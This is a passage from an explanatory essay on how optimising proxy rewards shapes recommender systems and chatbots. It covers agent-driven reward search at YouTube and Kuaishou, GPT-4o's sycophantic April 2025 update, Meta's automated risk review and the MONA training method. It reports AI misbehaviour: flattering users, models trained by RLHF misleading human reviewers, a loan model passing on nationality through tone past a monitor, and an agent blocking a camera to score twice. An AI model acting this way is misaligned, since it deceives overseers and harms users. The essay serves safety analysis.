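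Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from people, a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead human evaluators about whether factual answers and computer code are correct. Those evaluators were trying to judge accuracy, while a user who leaves a heart may just be pleased.

Meta's experiment shows that a model rewarded for real users' reactions can learn an unplanned cue and spread it through a live product. The simulations show that a model can also learn to lie and to target susceptible people. No study described here shows both in the same system. A company could look for both by running a live test like Meta's and asking a sample of users some days later whether the advice had been true and useful. It would have to examine small groups separately, since a model that harmed 2% of its users could still raise the average score.

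## 2024 to 2026: agents that search over the objective itself

Meta's researchers decided how much a heart should count when they trained their chatbot, trying weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Engineers who build social media feeds make the same decision for many signals at once. Their models predict how likely a user is to like, share, comment on or finish watching a post, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions:

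score = a₁f₁(u, i) + a₂f₂(u, i) + … + aₙfₙ(u, i)

Each f is the predicted chance of one behaviour by user u towards post i, and each a is the weight on that behaviour. For example, a recipe might have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a political insult has an 8% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 2, the recipe scores 0.22 and the insult 0.18. If the weight on a comment rises to 5, the recipe scores 0.25 and the insult 0.33.

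*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) cites public accounts that describe Facebook's and TikTok's feeds this way, and notes that Twitter published its exact weights. People traditionally chose such weights by hand. Companies have since let software choose them, and some now also let it rewrite the definition of the reward.

### Weights learned from a business goal

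Jeunen and colleagues worked at the social media company ShareChat and tested their method on two short-video platforms, where models predicted nine behaviours. Engineers there had searched for the weights that correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live tests. The new method treats each set of weights as an action in a bandit problem and a long-term goal, such as retention or growth, as the reward.

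The researchers gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and logged their behaviour for three weeks. They could then use this data to estimate how any other set of weights would have performed, counting users more heavily if their random weights were close to that set.

Picking the weights with the highest estimate would favour sets that got lucky in the data, a problem that Jeunen and colleagues link to Goodhart's law. They instead maximise a pessimistic lower bound:

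estimated reward − 1.96 × standard error

For example, weights with an estimated gain of 2% and a standard error of 1.5 points have a lower bound of about −0.9%. Weights with an estimated gain of 1% and a standard error of 0.3 points have a lower bound of 0.4%, so the method ranks them higher. The standard error is large when few users had similar weights. The usual formulas understate it in such cases, so the researchers added a correction that widens the interval.

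Retention was too noisy to serve as the reward. The intervals around the estimated gain were so wide that they included increases of up to 300%. The researchers instead used a learned metric, fitted to past A/B tests so that it would seldom miss a real change in the company's main goal or get the direction of that change wrong. They then compared the learned weights with the hand-tuned ones in two-week live tests.

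| Change with learned weights (95% interval) | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt metric rose on both platforms, but on platform A the test found no clear change in retention. Although retention there may have risen by up to 0.07%, a team could have reported success on the learnt metric without evidence that more users stayed. Retention was also a short-term measure here, because it counted whether a user opened the app the next day.

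### Marketing messages run by agents

*Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) applies learned weights to marketing messages. Its authors all work for aampe, which supplies the system they evaluate, so they have a commercial interest in the result. An "agent" here is a set of bandits that makes decisions for one user. It uses Thompson sampling to choose the timing, frequency and channel of messages, as well as features such as tone of voice, emoji and the offer. The system then sends the closest match from a catalogue that marketing staff maintain.

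The reward is a weighted sum of what the user does around the time of the message. Each event e, such as opening a page, gets the weight

wₑ = ln(P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal))

where the goal is something the business wants, such as a purchase. If users view an offer page in 40% of the periods that lead to a purchase and 10% of those that do not, a page view gets a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. Nobody has to decide that page views matter.

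The system also compares each user's change in behaviour with that of similar users who received no message. This helps establish whether a message caused the page view, but not whether causing more page views increases purchases, since people who already intend to buy also view the page.

In a three-week randomised experiment on an app for taxis, food delivery and other services, with 6.4 million users, the share of users who completed a goal event rose for all four features tested. The 99% interval for the increase was 0.07–0.13 percentage points for the weakest feature and 0.42–0.48 for the strongest. Some of the gain may come from sending more messages, because the treatment group received the agents' push notifications on top of the standard ones that both groups got. Abboud and colleagues report interest, conversions and sales, but not how many users turned notifications off.

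### YouTube's self-evolving recommender

Learned weights can only rebalance signals that engineers have already chosen. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that can add new signals. It uses language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans, writes code and runs tools. The agents improve an RL recommender that ranks videos on the page where people watch them.

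Wang and colleagues set this out as two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ stands for the recommender's internal weights, D for the logged data and L for the training error. Φ is the configuration: the training algorithm, the structure of the network and the definition of the reward. The outer problem is to find the best configuration:

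maximise E[M(θ*(Φ))] over Φ, subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the "north star" metrics, which the company ultimately cares about and can measure only in live tests. G(Φ) ≤ C is a limit on the system, such as its training cost. To choose between rewarding clicks alone and rewarding return visits as well, the news site would train a recommender on each reward, show both to readers and keep the one with the higher M.

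An Offline Agent generates proposals. Its prompt contains the current configuration, the metrics to improve, ranked by importance, and an Experiment Journal of past code changes and their results. For each proposal, the language model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a short explanation and a change to the configuration. Another instance of the model then checks the code for errors.

The Offline Agent takes on a different role, or "persona", for each kind of task. For changes to the training algorithm or network, it trains hundreds of candidates and keeps those with the lowest error. This does not work for rewards, because a recommender that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that must also predict satisfaction, which is harder. The reward persona instead queries the training logs for signals with "high correlation with user engagement metrics", then rewrites the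 label that the recommender learns to predict. One sample hypothesis in the paper is that the recommender has learned too much from clickbait, so the reward should penalise short clicks.

The best candidates join a queue, which an Online Agent tests in order of arrival unless engineers rearrange it. The Online Agent checks that each configuration works, monitors its training, and assigns it a share of live traffic. When the test ends, it writes the results into the journal, so that the Offline Agent can take account of proposals that looked good in the logs but failed with users.

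The limits on harm to users are less formal than the rest of the design. Wang and colleagues give only training cost as an example of the constraint in the outer problem. They put limits on metrics in the Offline Agent's prompt as instructions, such as to keep an unnamed metric from worsening by more than 1%. A new reward's effect on that metric is unknown until the reward is tried, so the instruction guides the language model's proposals but can't guarantee that they meet the limit. The Online Agent provides a firmer check during the live test, when it monitors the metrics and can stop the experiment if one crosses a threshold.

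### What the system found

The new reward combined signals of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, how strongly the user is attached to the channel, and the quality of the video. In a live test, it raised one metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.03% and one for the page concerned by 0.13%, both statistically significant at the 95% level. Changes to the training algorithm and network brought similar gains of up to 0.06% and 0.14%.

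Wang and colleagues do not name these metrics or explain how the system measures active engagement, which could include scrolling, searching or posting an angry comment. The result shows that the agents found a reward that improved the chosen metrics more than the engineers' version did, but it does not show that viewers were more satisfied.

The agents also had predictable weaknesses. Unless the prompt asked for exploration, they made small adjustments, such as changing a setting from 0.1 to 0.11. They omitted essential settings when asked to write out a full configuration and made textbook suggestions when the journal was empty.

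According to Wang and colleagues, engineers need only present the initial research idea and review the final metrics, though they can add instructions to the prompt. The paper does not describe any step where a person must approve a new reward before it reaches live users.

### How well agents do this work

*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that generates ideas, writes production code and runs live tests. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into ten launchable changes, which raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. *EvoRec* (2026) presents another, a recommender designed for "human-free operation", and reports that it raised revenue by 1.85% in a live test.

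These are companies' or developers' own accounts of systems that outsiders cannot run. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent test. It gave seven combinations of language model and agent software a working recommender to improve, a powerful processor and 12 hours. The six tasks used public data, and the agents never saw the answers used for the final score.

The agents beat the starting recommender in 35 of 42 combinations of agent and task, with an average gain of 16.1% over all 42. About two-thirds of that average comes from one task, TIGER, where the average gain was 63%. On three click-prediction tasks, the average gain was 3.1%. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to how much room each starting recommender left for improvement.

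The researchers also used a language model to classify 4,425 experiments that the agents ran. In 91.7% of them, the agents made engineering adjustments, mostly combining several trained models or tuning settings. Only 1.0%, about 44 experiments, changed the objective function, meaning what the recommender learned to predict or how training scored its errors. Agents scored 13.35% higher on average when the researchers supplied ideas from published papers and winning competition entries than when the agents relied on their own ideas.

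This suggests that agents rarely redesign an objective unless someone directs them to. YouTube's reward persona is instructed to do this, so the 1.0% figure does not predict how often such a system would. A more relevant task required one model to serve both search and recommendation. Five of the seven agents ended below the starting point, and Tian and colleagues found that agents struggled to improve one without harming the other. Designing a reward for a feed requires a similar balance, and some of the interests involved may have no score.

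### A correlation becomes a reward

A headline bandit may learn that misleading headlines get clicks, but its reward is still clicks, and a critic can identify that choice of reward. In objective search, a harmful proxy found in the logs can become part of the objective itself. It then affects how the recommender ranks every item, and later models learn from it too.

A signal can look valuable when it isn't. In an invented example, a news site has 1,000 loyal readers and 9,000 casual ones. Loyal readers comment more and return more, but commenting doesn't make anyone in either group more likely to return.

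| | Commented | Returned the next week |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal readers (1,000) | 20% | 80%, whether or not they commented |
| Casual readers (9,000) | 2% | 20%, whether or not they commented |

An agent that queries the logs will find that 52% of the 380 commenters returned, compared with 25% of everyone else. It might conclude that comments are a sign of satisfaction and propose a reward of 1 for a click and 10 for a comment. If headline B gets 5 clicks and 0.1 comments per 100 views, it scores 6. A headline that insults half its readers might get 4.5 clicks and 0.4 comments, scoring 8.5. The site would then favour insulting headlines because the agent mistook loyal readers' tendency to comment for a sign of satisfaction.

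A language model might compare loyal readers with one another, as a careful analyst would. Unlike a bandit, it can consider what a comment means and write down its reasons. With the penalty on short clicks, an agent proposed a remedy for a known harm. But such a remedy can fail, because a misleading article would escape the penalty if readers spent a minute on it before being disappointed.

### False winners from many trials

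Agents also run far more experiments. Wang and colleagues put the agents' output at about 100 a week, versus one to ten for engineers working by hand, though they do not say how many of the 100 are live tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. The chance of at least one false winner is therefore 12% in five tests of such changes (1 − 0.975⁵) and 92% in 100.

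The share of winners that are false depends on how many candidates really work. The table assumes 100 independent tests, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Candidates that really help | Real winners | False winners | Share of winners that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.25 | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.45 | 71% |

The last row may be plausible. *RecHarness* (2026) notes that agents have low success rates when a language model freely decides what to explore. If all 374 of Kuaishou's ideas had gone to a live test and none had any effect, about nine would still have looked like significant improvements, close to the ten that the company counted as launchable. This is a worst case, because Kuaishou's system filters ideas first and requires a minimum effect.

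A false winner among rewards stays in the system and shapes what later models learn, whereas one among headlines disappears with the article. If the journal lists the reward as a success, the agent may propose more changes like it. The reward may be harmless, but it was chosen for no good reason, and any harm it does outside the measured metrics comes without a benefit.

One standard remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 100. This keeps the chance of any false winner low, but requires about three times as many users per test for the same chance of detecting a real improvement. Another is to repeat each winning test. In the middle row, a second test would cut the false winners from 2.25 to about 0.06, but would also eliminate half the real ones. Wang and colleagues report significance at the 95% level and mention neither remedy.

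*AgentX* describes a different safeguard for model changes. Before training, an agent must state how a change should work and what should be visible inside the model if it does. In one case, a new component brought a tiny gain in accuracy, but the training logs showed that it was almost inactive. The system did not count the gain, and a one-line correction then produced a gain seven times as large. A similar rule for rewards could require an agent to predict, for example, that fewer readers will feel misled, and then to check that prediction as well as the main metric.

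People can add to the problem by asking an agent to keep looking until it finds something. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date from the data. An analyst's time once limited such searches, but an agent can run further comparisons quickly. The team behind the system it describes now audits completed sessions for attempts to search many metrics or time periods, exclude data afterwards, or extend a test after seeing its results.

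### Whether live tests correct bad proxies

The designers of these systems know that a reward can be misleading. Wang and colleagues write that a recommender may improve on a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied, so they added the outer loop. *AgentX* likewise treats live tests as the authoritative evaluation of every change.

This defence works against the reward for comments. In the example, comments do not bring readers back, so a live test measuring return visits would find no gain and the agent would record a failure. Engineers who write rewards by hand may test only a few, so an automated system could in principle remove more bad proxies than they do. Its rewards can also use richer signals than clicks, such as survey responses.

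But the live test removes only proxies that fail to raise the north star metric. If the insulting headlines bring some readers back to argue, return visits rise and the reward passes. This is plausible because Twitter's engagement-based ranking increased both the time people spent on the site and the anger they reported. Wang and colleagues name only one north star metric, watch time, as an example, and Kuaishou reports time in the app. Kleinberg and colleagues used a model to show that longer sessions can leave people worse off, and a reward that lengthened sessions in this way would pass the live test.

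A test can also be too short to detect harm. Wang and colleagues say that useful feedback takes days or weeks to arrive, and ShareChat's tests lasted two weeks. A reward that drives readers away only after three months would pass such a test. If engineers replace retention with a faster learnt metric, as Jeunen and colleagues did, the test itself relies on another proxy.

Guardrail metrics can stop some of these rewards, but companies may allow exceptions. Kuaishou blocks a launch that severely damages a guardrail metric, but it reviews moderate damage and can accept it if the gain is large enough. To weigh the two, it combines several business goals into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

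Searching over thousands of rewards also optimises the north star metric harder than testing a few hand-written versions did. A company could keep one measure out of the search, such as a survey that asks users weeks later whether their time was well spent. The agents would not see the results in their journal, so they could not optimise for them directly. But if the company uses the survey to decide which rewards to launch a hundred times a year, the survey gradually becomes a target too.

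## 2025 to 2026: what human review can and cannot catch

When people wrote every headline and reminder, they reviewed them as they worked. Once a model writes them, review has to be a separate step, and the company must decide what reviewers should look at. Reviewers at the news site from the earlier example could look at four things.

| Under review | Question for the reviewer | Problem that could still get through |
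|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Does the article deliver what this headline promises? | Each headline is fair, but one group of readers gets all the alarming ones |
| The policy | Which readers get which headlines? | All groups get the same share of misleading headlines |
| The objective | Should a comment count ten times as much as a click? | The weights look sensible, but insults turn out to be the easiest way to get comments |
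| The launch | Given the test results and any doubts, should this version replace the old one? | No test measured the harm, or the person deciding dismisses the doubts |

A company that reviews only its objectives and launches is still running an unsupervised search, because the cues the system finds reach users without anyone approving them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

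OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

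Each change had looked beneficial when engineers assessed it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes adds 0.12 points to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.04 with both, and training then makes flattery more common.

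Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared prompts, ran safety checks, and A/B tested it with a small number of users. In-house experts also talked to it at length, which staff call a "vibe check". The results on prepared prompts were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

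*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail about the decision. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised users. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but the company chose HH because of its metrics.

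Picking the version that users like best is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. If flattery makes users like a model more, they may have preferred HH in the A/B test partly because it flattered them. A larger test would have measured their preference more precisely, but it would not have shown the reason for it.

The experts noticed the problem by talking to the model, so reviewing single outputs worked at least in part. The failure came at the launch decision, where a vague objection was weighed against a measured gain. Overruling such an objection is not always a mistake, and neither account shows how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

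### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The company said in its first statement, on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Three days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

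The withdrawal did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

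The model therefore improved, but the pressure that had favoured HH continued. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about launches, because testing that would take another version that users like and testers distrust, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe one.

### How many replies a reviewer must read

OpenAI's testers could sense the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations, but they might never see a rarer harm. If one in every 1,000 items shown to users is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 items will include no harmful ones about 37% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for the Twitter audit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 items, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each.

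Harm that falls on a small group is even rarer in a random sample. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows what would happen if a model gave harmful replies to such a group one time in 20, which is an invented rate, and if all users received the same number of replies.

| Who receives harmful replies | Harmful share of all replies | Random replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Replies needed from the affected group alone |
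|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1 reply in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1% of users, 1 reply in 20 | 0.05% | about 6,000 | 59 |
| 0.07% of users, 1 reply in 20 | 0.0035% | about 86,000 | 59 |

Reading 86,000 replies at three minutes each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Reading the 59 replies to people in the group would take about three hours, so reviewers should separately sample each group that might be at risk.

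To do this, they need to know which groups those are and who belongs to them. A company may have no record of its users' mental health, and good reasons not to create one, but it does know how much people use its product. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes heavy users a sensible group to sample. Sampling them would not help with a model that targets people by an unexpected cue, such as their favourite colour, as the simulated therapy chatbot did.

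Reviewers can also read the replies whose probability rose by the largest factor during training. A developer can identify these because it has both the old and the new model, and can calculate how likely each was to write any given reply. Suppose that 0.1% of all replies are harmful, and that half of these are among the 1% of replies that training boosted most. Within that 1%, one reply in 20 is harmful, so 59 replies are again enough. For single words, a simple count before and after training may be enough, as it was for "bye" in Meta's chatbot.

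Harmless style changes may fill the top of such a list. The comparison also misses any harm that the old model already caused. For example, comparing HH only with GG would have made HH look less sycophantic than it was, so reviewers should also include an older version.

### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

A reviewer who reads a faulty reply must still recognise the fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes this harder. They used two small language models. One answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

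The researchers trained the first model with two different reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that these reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available, and 0 otherwise.

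Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced the output before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before → after |
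|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become careless.

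The trained question-answering model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so the students relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test a reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

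Reviewers' errors increase the number of items they need to read. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers approve 70% of the harmful ones, they need to read about 10,000 items for a 95% chance of rejecting at least one, compared with about 3,000 if they rejected every harmful item they read.

These were small models, and the time limits were tight. The correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so people could answer the questions. A company might therefore catch more by having reviewers study fewer items for longer. Automated detectors may not catch what reviewers miss. A method that uses a model's internal numbers had been almost perfect at finding faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but here it did little better than guessing.

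Wen and colleagues warned that developers' own spot checks could fail in the same way. Seven months later, some of OpenAI's testers did sense that something was wrong with GPT-4o, probably because flattery is easier to notice than a subtle error in a program. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a different remedy for sycophancy, showing evaluators a simulation of what happens after the user follows the advice. If the simulation shows a business plan losing money, for example, praise for the plan looks less helpful to them.

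### MONA: rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Strategies with many steps are harder to review because each step can look innocent. In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a way to train systems so that they have no incentive to learn strategies their overseers do not understand.

Instead of adding up later rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, MONA chooses the action that maximises

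r + A

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who may be a person or a model trained on people's judgements, gives this score without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In the earlier example of a political recommender, showing a strongly left-wing user a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks immediately but can add 1.16 over the next 29 recommendations. Under MONA those later clicks do not count, so the system shows the article only if the overseer rates its future usefulness at least 0.3 higher than that of a left-wing one. An editor who wants readers to see opposing views might rate it that highly, and the article would then polarise the user despite the editor's intentions.

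Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time.
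- A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. With MONA, it did not.

In the loan setting, ordinary training taught the model to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's tiny surplus of income over expenses as a strength, and an English applicant's identical surplus as a concern. A second model that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged anything. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

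The monitor had not caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The approval must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries again carried hints about nationality. But the overseer's estimates do not have to be very accurate. In the camera setting, the agent could still learn the task safely from noisy estimates, although it sometimes had to look more than one step ahead.

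A system trained with MONA will get less reward than one free to exploit everything that works, and it will miss good strategies whose value its overseers cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts first took for a blunder, played by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. For an engagement system, some of the lost reward would be clicks that the company is better off without, but the company could not easily tell which clicks those were.

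For today's systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring rather than MONA. MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because it removes only the incentive for schemes that take several steps, and a flattering reply earns a thumbs-up in one. A system trained with MONA also still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its actions, which is the weakness Wen and colleagues measured.

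### Meta automates much of its risk review

Large companies change their products too often for experts to examine every change closely. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Until 2025, people did almost all of its reviews for privacy risks and harms such as misinformation, and they had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users.

On 31 May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). According to internal documents cited in the report, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, only those that involve new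 risks or on which a team wants more advice. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not experts in privacy and have little incentive to prioritise it. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, but that people must check it.

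Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed that the system uses a questionnaire and gives an instant decision, but said that it applies rules people wrote in advance, for example on deleting data, and sends anything the rules do not cover to a person. By his account too, a change that raises no flag can launch without a person examining it first.

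In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) describes an arrangement in which AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later, while people still review high or novel risks. By March 2026, AI did a first pass in most cases and experts double-checked it for accuracy. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, says the system finds problems earlier and applies standards more consistently, but publishes no error rates.

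Automation suits rules that someone can write down, such as a deadline for deleting data, because software can check them every time. A harmful proxy is harder to catch because the team launching the product may not know about it. Engineers with a system like Netflix's artwork bandit could truthfully answer on a review form that it does not use race. A human reviewer who saw only that form might approve the system, as an automated review might, but could also ask a question that was not on it, such as which users see which picture.

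Later audits show how often the automated process fails, but they prevent few of the failures. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and 1% of them, or 270, miss a serious risk. An audit of 300 random decisions would include about three of these on average, with a 95% chance of including at least one. The other 267 changes would stay in the product unless the auditors searched for similar cases, and users would already have been exposed to all 270.

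Meta is also shifting the review of individual posts from people to language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models took over about half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The company says that in tests its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some of the remaining teams had lost half their staff.

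Both claims could be true. Suppose human moderators misjudge 10% of posts in every language, while the models misjudge 8% of posts in the larger languages, which account for 90% of all posts, and 15% in the smaller ones. The models' overall error rate would be 8.7%. They would make 13% fewer mistakes than the moderators overall, but 50% more on posts by people who write in the smaller languages.
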